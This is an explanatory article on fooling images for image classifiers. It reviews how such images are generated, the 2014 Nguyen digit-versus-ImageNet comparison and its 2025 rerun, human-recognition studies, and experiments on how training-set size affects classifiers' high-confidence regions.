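# Whether more training data, more classes or stronger constraints remove fooling examples from image classifiers

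## What fooling examples are and why scale was expected to help

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, with a confidence between 0 and 100%. A fooling example, or fooling image, is a picture that people cannot recognise but that a classifier puts into one of its classes with high confidence, such as white static labelled "lion" at 99.99%. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) named these pictures in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* and made them for two neural networks. One had learned to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training scans, and the other had learned to sort the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 classes. The digit network was easier to fool, at least with static, so the researchers suggested that more training images and more classes might reduce the problem.

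### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. AlexNet, the ImageNet network in the 2014 experiments, takes 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, so its input is 154,587 numbers.

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a fixed offset. It does this once per class, and the result is the class's logit, or raw score. The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer-vision course, have a toy version with four pixels and three classes. The pixels are 56, 231, 24 and 2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the offset is 1.1, so the cat logit is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The same calculation with the other classes' weights and offsets gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship". Dividing all the weights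 and offsets by 100, to keep the next step readable, makes the logits −0.97, 4.38 and 0.61.

The softmax formula then turns logits into confidences. For logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the confidence in class 1 is

exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

and likewise for the other two. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the reasons for the exponentials: they are never negative, and they keep the classes in the same order as their logits. Dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. In the example exp(4.38) is about 79.8, while the other two come to 1.8 and 0.4, so "dog" gets 97.3%, "ship" 2.2% and "cat" 0.5%.

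A deep network passes the numbers through many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step between them, before the final layer produces the logits. Softmax then turns the logits into confidences as before. Because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, a confidence of 97.3% means that "dog" is far ahead of "cat" and "ship", not that the picture looks much like a dog. The classifier also has no output for "none of these". The closest it can come is to spread its confidence evenly, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that this seldom happens, because the exponentials favour whichever class is ahead.

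### Adversarial examples and unfamiliar photographs

Adversarial examples look like a similar failure, but they start from a picture that the classifier gets right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would switch its label to one they had chosen. They got AlexNet to label a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich" with changes that people can't see, averaging about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An adversarial example therefore has a right answer that the classifier misses, whereas a fooling image has no right answer on the classifier's list. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use the older name "rubbish class" for fooling images and say that a classifier should respond to them by spreading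 its confidence nearly evenly across the classes.

The other lookalike is an ordinary photograph of something the classifier has no class for. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. People recognise the aeroplane, but the network must divide 100% of its confidence between cat and dog, and it may strongly favour one if the aeroplane shares a feature that separates the two animals. Classifiers usually rely on what *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption, that test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Any image that breaks this assumption, natural or synthetic, is out-of-distribution. Fooling images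 are out-of-distribution too, but they come from a deliberate search for images that score highly for a class they don't belong to. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that unfamiliar images tend to get lower top confidences than correctly classified ones, so a cut-off on confidence catches some of them. The cut-off is less useful against fooling images, because the search raises that confidence and can aim to exceed the cut-off.

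Researchers disagree about how recognisable these pictures are to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the patterned fooling images from 2014, each with the network's label and a random one drawn from the rest of the set. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. When people could choose from all 48 labels, they matched the network about 10% of the time, against 2% for guessing. They did no better than chance on 21 of the 48 images, while a few images, such as a chain-link fence, do depict their class. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues offered four labels that all shared some surface feature of the image, and agreement was only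 28.5%, against 25% for guessing.

Both results can be true because many fooling images carry a hint of the class, such as an orange curve or a grid of rectangles. The hint makes sense to someone who has just read the label, but it is rarely enough to name the class without the label. When it is enough, the image is not a fooling image in the strict sense, and any average over a full set includes a few of these.

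### How to make one

To make a fooling example, an algorithm starts from noise or a blank image and repeatedly changes it, keeping each change that raises the classifier's confidence in the target class.

The four-pixel classifier is enough to show it. Say the target is "cat" and the start is a black picture.

| Pixels | Cat | Dog | Ship | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 33.4% | 34.1% | 32.6% | start |
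| 0, 200, 0, 0 | 2.3% | 87.4% | 10.2% | undo |
| 0, 0, 0, 255 | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | keep |

The classifier labels an image of one white pixel on a black background "cat" with 99.1% confidence. A lecturer made up the weights, but the same mechanism applies to real classifiers. This pixel, the fourth in the image, has a large weight for "cat" and almost none for the other classes, so raising its value far enough makes the classifier answer "cat" whatever the rest of the image looks like.

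Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, run almost exactly this procedure on full-size ImageNet classifiers. Their program picks a random pixel and one of its three colour channels, tries a random value there, and keeps the value only if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises. It repeats this up to 50,000 times per class. Each run of the classifier is one query, and the search budget is the maximum number of queries allowed for each target class. Researchers repeat the search for every class and usually report the median confidence over all target classes.

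Other searches differ in how they propose changes. Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm that stores the best image so far for each class and mutates one of them at random. The result replaces any stored image that it beats. In one version the mutations change single pixels, which produces static. In the other they change a small network that computes colour from position, which produces symmetrical and repeating patterns. A search with access to the classifier's weights doesn't need trial and error, because it can calculate for every pixel at once which direction raises the target's confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single calculated step from random noise, on a network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On average over the classes, 75% of attempts got past 50% confidence in the target. "Airplane" was the hardest class, at about 25%, but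 failed attempts could be repeated with new noise.

### What the training loss covers

So why would a classifier with good accuracy respond like this to static? Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss. For a standard classifier, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write it out, the loss is the average, over the training images, of

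−log(confidence in the correct class)

The dog picture above adds −log(0.973), or about 0.027, to the loss before averaging. The picture with one white pixel adds nothing, because it is not in the training set. If a network had enough freedom to change its answer on that picture from "cat" to "ship" while its answers on the training images stayed the same, the loss would not change.

The loss does affect such pictures indirectly, by making the classifier more confident in its wrong answers. Doubling every weight and offset in the toy classifier cuts the dog picture's contribution to the loss from 0.027 to 0.0006, so training favors this change. It also raises the classifier's confidence that the white-pixel picture is a cat from 99.1% to 99.995%.

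A classifier also needs some confidence far from its training images to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues point out that the same object seen from another viewpoint can be far away in pixel space, and a good network should still label it correctly. The loss doesn't specify how far from the training images that confidence should extend.

Nguyen and colleagues explained fooling images by contrasting discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns only p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. It divides the space of possible images among its classes, and the share assigned to "lion" may be vastly larger than the part that lion photographs occupy. A class's high-confidence region is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class with more than some stated confidence, and a fooling image is a point in such a region that looks like nothing recognizable.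 A generative model also represents p(x), the probability of the image itself. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that static would have a very low p(x), which could be a reason to distrust the label. They could not test this in 2014 because generative models could not yet handle images as large as ImageNet's.

By 2025 they did. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, build classifiers that learn p(x|y), the probability of the image given each label, and then use Bayes' rule to work back to the label:

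p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Because Bayes' rule divides by p(x), a generative classifier can be confident about an image that is very improbable under every class. If two classes are equally common and an image has probability 10⁻⁹ under "cat" and 10⁻¹² under "dog", the classifier labels it a cat with 99.9% confidence. A generative classifier therefore helps in the way that Nguyen and colleagues had in mind only if the system also checks p(x) before accepting the label.

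### Three remedies

The case for more images is that they should reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of a small training set. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that 60,000 digits were few enough to cause overfitting, and that a larger set would teach a network what distinguishes each class. They saw a hint of this in ImageNet, where cats and dogs, which are heavily represented, were among the hardest classes to fool.

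The resistance of cats and dogs to fooling also suggests that more classes might help. ImageNet has many separate breeds of dog, and an image that scores high for "Japanese spaniel" tends to score high for "Blenheim spaniel" too, which lowers the confidence in both. Softmax also adds a term to its denominator for each new class. If all the other classes tie, the target's logit must exceed theirs by 6.8 to reach 99% confidence with ten classes, and by 11.5 with a thousand. This lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so adding classes makes high confidence only moderately harder to reach. Cats and dogs have both more images and more classes, so their resistance cannot show which is responsible.

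Stronger constraints act on the network directly. Goodfellow and colleagues mention weak regularisation, meaning too little pressure on a network to stay simple, as an early suspected cause of adversarial examples, though they blame the networks' nearly linear behaviour. The most common form of regularisation, weight decay, penalises large weights. Smaller weights mean smaller logits, and Hein and colleagues treat it as well known that this alone reduces overconfidence. But halving all the weights and offsets in the toy classifier lowers its confidence in the genuine dog, from 97.3% to 81.9%, more than in the white-pixel "cat", from 99.1% to 88.4%. A more selective constraint is worst-case training, in which the network trains on the most damaging input found near each sample instead of the sample itself.

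Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding an extra class for the fooling images. This increases the number of classes, but its purpose is to give the loss a term for images that belong to none of the others. It is difficult to choose which images to put in that class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) calls training on out-of-distribution images a "seemingly straightforward" approach, but warns that networks might have to be exceedingly large to learn both to classify in-distribution images and to detect out-of-distribution ones.

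### What "removed" can mean

If someone applies one of these remedies and reports that the fooling images are gone, this may mean only that a particular search failed to find them. Gupta and colleagues reran the 2014 pixel-by-pixel evolutionary search on AlexNet with its original budget of 8,000 queries per class, and reached a median confidence of 25.89%. With 50,000 queries and a larger population of images, the median on the same network was 99.91%. A search can also get stuck at an image that no single small change improves, even though images with much higher confidence exist elsewhere. A search therefore gives only a lower limit on the highest confidence an image can reach.

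A stronger claim is that confidence falls across all searches, whether they produce static or patterns and whether or not they have access to the weights, including searches with large budgets and searches designed with the remedy in mind. This is good evidence, but it covers only the searches people have thought of, and a remedy can pass for years before someone finds a better search.

The strongest possible result is a proof that no fooling examples exist. But "unrecognisable to people" has no mathematical definition, so a proof has to cover some set that does, such as every image within a fixed distance of a given noise image. In the other direction, Hein and colleagues proved that for a very common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number drives the confidence in some class towards 100%. Pixel values have a maximum, however, so the theorem does not settle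 whether such inputs exist among actual images.

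## The first comparison of digits and photographs, and its rerun

The idea that more images and more classes would reduce fooling comes from one comparison that Nguyen and colleagues made in December 2014. They ran the same searches against LeNet, their small MNIST digit network, and AlexNet. Static fooled LeNet on every digit but failed on most of AlexNet's classes.

Both networks came pre-trained with the Caffe software package. LeNet mislabelled 0.94% of its test digits. AlexNet's top label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, about two percentage points worse than the original AlexNet.

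### Two ways to store an image

The two versions of the evolutionary search differ in what they store and mutate.

The pixel encoding, which produces static, is a list of every pixel value. A digit-sized image has 28 by 28 grey values, or 784 numbers. An ImageNet-sized image has 256 by 256 pixels with three values each (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 numbers. The search starts from random noise. To make a new image, it copies an old one, and each number in the copy has a 10% chance of being shifted by a random amount.

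The pattern encoding stores each image as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes colour from position. Its units compute simple functions, such as sines and bell curves, that make the image regular. A bell curve applied to x makes the left half mirror the right, and a sine applied to y makes bands that repeat from top to bottom. Mutations change the CPPN's weights, units and connections, so a single mutation can change the entire image.

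Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred recognisable pictures from CPPNs by choosing which pictures became the parents of the next generation. AlexNet often gave these pictures labels related to the names their breeders had chosen. Nguyen and colleagues therefore hoped that a search guided by a classifier would also produce recognisable pictures.

### The 2014 results

On LeNet, every run of the pixel search found static that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, in fewer than 50 generations (rounds of making new images and keeping the winners). By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% for both the pixel search and the CPPN search. The CPPN patterns contained some strokes, but none looked like a handwritten digit. Those labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the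 lower half.

AlexNet gave very different results. After 20,000 generations of the pixel search, its median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although the search reached 99% for 45 classes. The CPPN search reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% for those it labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. A typical CPPN pattern therefore got about as much confidence as a correctly labelled photograph, while typical static from the pixel search got less than a mislabelled one.

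The patterns seem to work by containing a few features, often repeated many times, that separate the target class from all the others. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements by hand, the confidence fell slightly in many images, so the extra copies were contributing. Few natural photographs show many rows of remote-control buttons. The researchers concluded that these networks learn small and middle-sized features more than the overall layout of an object.

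Many of these features are common to several networks. The researchers trained two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved 1,000 patterns on each, and tested each set on the other copy. The two copies gave the same top label to 64.4% of the patterns, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. The overlap was smaller between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network of the time with a different design. They agreed on 20.7% of the patterns evolved for GoogLeNet, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. Averaging the confidences of three networks didn't prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, the search reached 90% average confidence for 231 classes, and the median across classes was 65.2%.

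The same paper contains evidence that AlexNet's low median confidence for static was due to the search method. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a search that used the network's weights to follow the gradient, starting from the average ImageNet photograph plus faint noise. For 20 example classes, this search quickly produced mostly unrecognisable images that AlexNet classified with more than 99.99% confidence. High-confidence images of this kind therefore existed for AlexNet, but the pixel search had not found them.

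### The dog and cat classes

The CPPN search reached only low confidence on dogs and cats, which form one block from class 157 to class 286. This may be because the training set has more pictures of dogs, because the classes include more similar breeds, or both. With more pictures, AlexNet may devote more of its units to dogs and so overfit them less.

ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images in every class, so it has more dog pictures only because it has more dog classes. Merging all the breeds into a single "dog" class and retraining on the same pictures could separate the two explanations. Fooling images for dogs should remain hard to produce if the amount of data explains the difficulty, but become easy if competition between breeds does. Nguyen and colleagues did not run this test, but they noticed that the best images for three toy-dog breeds in a single run looked alike, which fits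 the explanation based on competing classes.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to data or classes, is that the bold, regular shapes CPPNs draw suit baseballs and remote controls better than fur and faces.

### What else differed

Dataset size was only one of the differences between the two tests.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.3 million |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
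| Training images per class | about 6,000 | about 1,300 |
| Numbers in a pixel-encoded image | 784 | 196,608 |
| Network | LeNet | AlexNet |
| Pixel search: generations | 200 | 20,000 |
| Pixel search: median confidence | 99.99% | 21.59% |
| CPPN search: generations | 200 | 5,000 |
| CPPN search: median confidence | 99.99% | 88.11% |

The third row fits poorly with the idea that LeNet was easy to fool because it had too little data. ImageNet is the larger dataset in total, but LeNet had more than four times as many examples of each class as AlexNet. If overfitting depends on the number of examples per class, LeNet should have overfit less than AlexNet.

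With 1,000 classes instead of ten, the search on AlexNet needed a larger lead in the target's logit to reach the same confidence. It also had about 250 times as many pixel values to set. Nguyen and colleagues scored each ImageNet image by averaging AlexNet's confidence over ten crops (the centre, the four corners and their mirror images), so a lucky arrangement of pixels had to produce high confidence in several positions at once.

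The search budget is harder to judge from the table, because 20,000 generations looks large next to 200. Each generation produced 400 images, which makes 8 million in all, or 8,000 for each of the 1,000 classes. The mutation schedule may have wasted part of that. Each mutation changed 10% of the numbers at first, and this share halved every 1,000 generations. If the program followed this schedule to the end, a mutation changed nearly 20,000 numbers at the start, about 19 after 10,000 generations, and on average fewer than one after 15,000. In the last quarter of the run, most new images would have been exact copies of old ones.

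Because all these things differed at once, the 2014 comparison doesn't show which of them made AlexNet harder to fool with static. The network itself may not have been the reason, since a longer search might have removed the difficulty.

### The rerun with a larger budget

In December 2025 Gupta and colleagues tried the longer search. They reimplemented both 2014 searches and first ran them on AlexNet with the original settings, getting medians within five points of the original ones. They then gave both searches 50,000 queries per class and added two newer networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network that, like AlexNet, slides small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and passes information between all of them. The last row of the table is SPOOF, the researchers' own search. All the figures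 are for networks not retrained on fooling images.

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, 2014 settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Patterns, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Static, 2014 settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Static, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

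With the larger search budget, AlexNet's median confidence for static rose almost to LeNet's. The network, its training images and its classes were the same in both runs, so the 2014 gap came mostly from the smaller search budget. It is no longer evidence that training on 1.3 million images protects a network.

In the extended runs, however, Gupta and colleagues raised both the number of generations, from 20,000 to 50,000, and the population, from 400 images to 1,000. A larger population maintains more variety, so the improvement may not come only from the extra queries.

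ResNet-50 responded less, rising from 28.67% to 79.51%. ViT-B/16 had already reached 95.08% at the old budget, and the search succeeded for all 1,000 classes. If Nguyen and colleagues had tested a ViT-B/16 in 2014, they would have found static that fooled an ImageNet network almost as easily as static fooled LeNet, and might never have suggested that ImageNet's size protected against fooling.

The table also shows that which network is hardest to fool depends on the search. AlexNet is the easiest of the three to fool with patterns and the hardest to fool with SPOOF, so a claim that one network resists fooling better than another has to specify the search.

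### SPOOF, one pixel at a time

SPOOF is much simpler than the evolutionary searches because it doesn't keep a population of images or combine them. It starts from a black image of 224 by 224 pixels and tries one random value at a time, keeping only those that raise the confidence in the target class. To save time, the program works on 1,000 images at once, one for each class. A full run on AlexNet takes about 12 minutes, compared with 74 hours for the extended pattern search.

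An image of this size has 150,528 numbers, so 50,000 steps can change at most a third of them. Gupta and colleagues counted the accepted changes as a share of the image's pixels. The median share was 1.25% on ResNet-50, which is about 630 changes, or one for roughly every 80 steps. It was 2.35% on AlexNet and 3.62% on ViT-B/16. The finished image is a black square with scattered coloured dots, and ResNet-50 gives such images more than 98% confidence for half of its classes.

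On ResNet-50, SPOOF did far better than the evolutionary pixel search with the same number of queries, 98.02% against 79.51%. One likely reason is that SPOOF tests each change separately, while the evolutionary search changes many pixels at once and has to accept or reject the helpful and harmful changes together. The starting image also matters. Gupta and colleagues also started SPOOF from a white image, which worked with a modest delay, and from random noise, which worked least well. ResNet-50 was the hardest model to fool from noise and ViT-B/16 the easiest. The evolutionary search always starts from noise, which makes its task harder.

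SPOOF failed to fool some classes, which the medians do not show. On AlexNet the median confidence was 96.85% but the mean was only 75.42%, and on ResNet-50 the mean was 79.53%, so a sizeable minority of classes must have stayed well below the median. Gupta and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of classes that a search fooled within its budget, which for SPOOF was 89.12% on AlexNet and 96.04% on ResNet-50. This rate evidently counts images with modest confidence as successes, because the 2014-style search for static on AlexNet had a success rate of 65.40% with a median confidence of only 25.89%.

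SPOOF also gives a fairer comparison between digits and photographs, because it runs the same search on both. On LeNet it reached 99.68% within 500 queries, after changing about a fifth of the pixels. The ImageNet networks got 100 times as many queries, but their images have 192 times as many input values. By this rough measure, photograph networks take more queries to fool because their images are bigger, and they don't take more per input value. The measure can't rule out an effect from the number of classes, which also differs by a factor of 100.

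### Same photographs, different networks

AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 all learned the same 1,000 classes from the same ImageNet photographs. At the 2014 budget, static reached 28.67% on ResNet-50 and 95.08% on ViT-B/16. The number of images or classes can't explain this difference, so it must come from the networks' design, size or training method.

Gupta and colleagues tested one network of each design, so their results can't separate these causes. They used ready-made networks from the software library PyTorch, which offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50, an older one with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet and a newer one with 80.9%. They don't say which set they used. The design is identical, and the improvement comes from a new training recipe, which PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* describes. Repeating the search on both sets would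 show how much the recipe alone matters.

More accurate networks were not consistently harder to fool. PyTorch lists its AlexNet at 56.5% accuracy, about 20 points or more below either version of ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was harder to fool than AlexNet with patterns, and with static at the larger budget, but slightly easier to fool with SPOOF.

In the rerun, SPOOF reached a mean confidence of 99.41% on ViT-B/16 across all 1,000 classes, so the classes together fell 590 percentage points short of 100%. Even if the 130 dog and cat classes accounted for the whole shortfall, they would still average about 95.5%. ViT-B/16 was trained on the same surplus of dog pictures and the same large number of competing breeds as AlexNet, but these gave it almost no protection against SPOOF.

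This argument doesn't apply to patterns, where the block first appeared. The extended pattern search reached a mean of 87.23% on ViT-B/16, which easily leaves room for 130 resistant classes. Extra data or rival breeds could still make it harder to fool a network with patterns. A comparison of three networks trained on one dataset also can't show how a larger or smaller dataset would have affected any of them.

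### Can people recognise the images?

All these results count as fooling only if people can't recognise the images. Nguyen and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not test whether other people could recognise them. They also noted that many of the patterns contain some features of the target class. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background.

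Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online for each of several experiments. In the easiest, people chose between the network's label and a random one, and agreement with the network was 74%. The next experiment replaced the random label with the network's second choice, so people had to choose, for example, between "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden blob. Agreement fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. When people saw all 48 labels, agreement was about 10%, and it stayed there when the researchers asked "What is this?" instead of asking people to guess the machine's answer. Still, the network's label was among people's five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% for guessing.

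Another experiment used eight of the static images from 2014. People saw all eight at once, together with a class name and five photographs of that class, and picked the image that matched. They agreed with the network 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and agreement was above chance for each image. Zhou and Firestone noticed that on close inspection these images often have a small object-like shape near the centre. People also got better with practice.

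The dispute that followed was partly about how to measure people's agreement with the network. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance, which was 88% and 90% in the two experiments with 48 labels. Dujmović and colleagues objected that, on this measure, a person who matches the network on 2 of 48 images counts the same as one who matches it on all 48. By their calculation, 45% of blindfolded people would count as better than chance. None of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with the network on half of the images.

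Firestone replied in a signed review, which eLife published with the paper and a response from Dujmović and colleagues. The 2014 paper had called the images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and Firestone argued that the share of people who beat chance is a fair test of that claim. The claim that a diet is totally ineffective is wrong if 95% of dieters lose some weight, however little each loses. Firestone also quoted a message from Nguyen, who agreed that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". Dujmović and colleagues accepted that their results, too, contradict the claim that every image is completely uninterpretable. They still rejected the stronger statements in the 2019 paper, such as "surprisingly universal agreement", and attributed the agreement to superficial features like colour and to a few pictures that actually show their class.

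Their own experiments tested how much the agreement depends on the choice of images. For each of ten classes, they asked 100 people which of the five patterns from the 2014 search looked most and least like the class. New groups then chose among four labels for the selected patterns. Agreement was well above the 25% expected from guessing for the patterns that looked most like their class, and below 25% for those that looked least like it, although the network gave both sets the same high confidence. Firestone objected that anyone who looks for undecipherable images will find some. This is a fair defence of the 2019 result, which used the images that Nguyen and colleagues had chosen to print. But a classifier that gives high confidence to the least recognisable patterns is still fooled by them, even if other patterns for the same class make some sense.

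Another of their experiments compared all four kinds of image from 2014, with ten labels to choose from. Agreement was about 26% for the images that had fooled AlexNet. For LeNet's patterns it was slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, and for LeNet's static it was no better than guessing. The digit and photograph results also differ in the images themselves, since the LeNet static is unrecognisable, whereas some of the ImageNet patterns behind the 88.11% median contain real hints of their class. Part of AlexNet's confidence in patterns may therefore be less of a mistake than LeNet's confidence in static.

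Dujmović and colleagues generated their own static for a cleaner test. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, classified the image with more than 99% confidence. People saw three of these images alongside photographs of the target class and had to pick the one that belonged to that class. They did no better than guessing, and no image scored significantly above chance.

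Firestone called this the most interesting part of the paper and agreed that it shows chance-level performance, but disputed what follows from it. Human eyes can't resolve differences that a network reads directly from the pixel values, so people may fail on static because of their eyesight and not because they recognise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't explain why the same algorithm produces some images that people can match and others that they can't. That reply works for patterns, whose features are plainly visible, but it is weaker for static, where the disagreement is unresolved. The disagreement matters little for deciding what counts as a fooling image, since people fail to recognise the static under either explanation.

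Their last experiment used 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten ImageNet networks gave the same label. When the wrong labels offered also shared visible features with the image, two networks chose the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. Agreement among many networks on a label is therefore no sign that people will see it too.

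Gupta and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise SPOOF's images, so the claim that nobody could rests on how the images look. The claim is plausible, because SPOOF changes about 1% to 4% of the pixels on a black background. The most similar images that anyone has tested with people are the gradient-made static. A few classes, such as "bubble", would still be worth checking, because scattered dots might give people a hint.

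In all the tests by Zhou and Firestone and by Dujmović and colleagues, people had to pick a label, so even someone who saw no object in the image chose one, possibly by colour. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, gave people a "cannot tell" option, but used a different kind of image. Borji changed small CIFAR-10 photographs more and more while keeping the network's original, correct label. People recognised 85% of the unaltered photographs. At the largest changes they recognised 8% and chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, while the network was still right on every image with nearly 100% confidence. Only five people took part, and the figures for the largest changes rest on 12 answers. The images also began as photographs of the class that the network named, which is not true of fooling images.

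## Experiments that vary only the number of training images

The 2014 comparison changed the number of training images together with the classes, the image size, the network and the search. A cleaner test trains the same kind of network on small and large parts of one dataset. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) did this with CIFAR-10 in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, so every network had the same ten classes and image size. They measured the size of each class's high-confidence region, rather than counting fooling images, and found that more training images made the regions larger.

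### Measuring a region by slicing through it

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so every possible image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Testing random points could not map the regions where a classifier is confident, because any feasible number of points would leave almost all of the space unexplored. Fort and colleagues instead searched inside random flat slices of the space.

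In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost certainly cross an infinite plane, because their dimensions, one and two, add up to three. Two random lines will almost certainly miss each other, because their dimensions add up to only two. In general, a random flat slice will almost certainly meet a flat region if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. Someone who doesn't know a region's dimension can therefore estimate it by trying slices of increasing dimension and noting when they start to hit the region.

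For one class, say "cat", the procedure is:

1. Pick a training photograph of some other class as the starting point.
2. Pick d random directions at right angles to one another. Each is a pattern of changes to the pixels, and the slice consists of every image that adds some amount of each pattern to the photograph. The search now has d numbers to adjust instead of 3,072.
3. Adjust those numbers by following the gradient of the network's confidence in "cat", and record the highest confidence reached.
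4. Repeat this ten times with new photographs and directions, and then for other values of d.
5. Fit a curve to the results and read off the d at which the confidence reaches 50%.

Subtracting that d from 3,072 gives the dimension of the region. For a 20-layer ResNet with more than 90% test accuracy, all ten regions had more than 3,000 dimensions, so slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to intersect them.

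"Dimension" has a special meaning here. In the ordinary sense every one of these regions has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to any pixel leaves the confidence above 50%. Fort and colleagues use an effective dimension, which depends on how wide the region looks from the starting photograph. They define it as w², where w is a measure of width called the Gaussian width, scaled so that a flat region of n dimensions has a w of √n. A theorem by Yehoram Gordon then says that a random slice of d dimensions misses the region with a probability of at least

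1 − 3.5 · exp(−(√(3,072 − d) − w)² / 18)

as long as w is smaller than √(3,072 − d). For a region with an effective dimension of 2,000 and slices of 50 dimensions, this comes to about 99%. A small, distant region has a low effective dimension even if it is solid, so a "higher-dimensional" region is one that is larger or closer to the starting point.

The theorem assumes a reliable way to tell whether a slice hits the region. The experiments check this with a gradient search, which can get stuck before reaching the region, so the measured dimensions are lower limits.

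### More images, larger regions

Fort and colleagues trained ResNets on 250, 500, 1,500, 5,000, 15,000 and all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training photographs. They trained two networks at each size, and every network learned to label its training photographs perfectly. To imitate a larger dataset, they also trained on all 50,000 with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the photographs.

For all ten classes, the slice dimension needed to reach 50% fell as the training set grew, and it fell again with augmentation. The regions had far fewer than 3,072 dimensions with the smallest training sets, but nearly filled the space with the full set and augmentation.

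The network trained on 250 photographs had the smallest regions of meaningless images that it classified confidently. If fooling comes from overfitting to a small dataset, as Nguyen and colleagues hypothesized, this network should have had the largest regions, and the regions should have shrunk as the number of training images grew.

A second experiment suggests why. When Fort and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, a ResNet could still memorise all the training photographs, but its high-confidence regions were clearly smaller than with the true labels. Memorising photographs one by one gives a network little reason to be confident about other images. But if it learns what cats have in common, it must also be confident about cats it has never seen, and that confidence seems to extend to many other images too.

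Fort and colleagues guess, more specifically, that with little data a class may consist of separate patches, which further examples join together. They did not test this. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports a related result for GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The researchers made two synthetic images for the class "golf ball", one that partly resembled a golf ball and one that contained only fine patterns or noise, and found a path of other high-scoring images between them. A recognisable and an unrecognisable image can therefore belong to the same connected region. But the study did not vary the number of training images, so it cannot show that more data joins the patches.

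Wider layers, which give a network more capacity, also made the regions larger. (One sentence in the appendix states the opposite, but the plots and the rest of that paragraph show them growing.) A vision transformer pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset and then trained on CIFAR-10 also had very large regions, although its accuracy was above 97%.

The experiment on training-set size has two weaknesses. First, region size also depends on how long a network trains. Regions were hard to find midway through training and grew towards the end. Fort and colleagues do not report how many training steps they used for each subset. If every network made the usual 200 passes through its data, the one with 50,000 photographs had 200 times as many weight updates as the one with 250, and part of the trend may come from this difference. Second, if confidence changes more erratically in networks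 trained on little data, the search may get stuck more often, which would make their regions look too small.

### Averaging several networks

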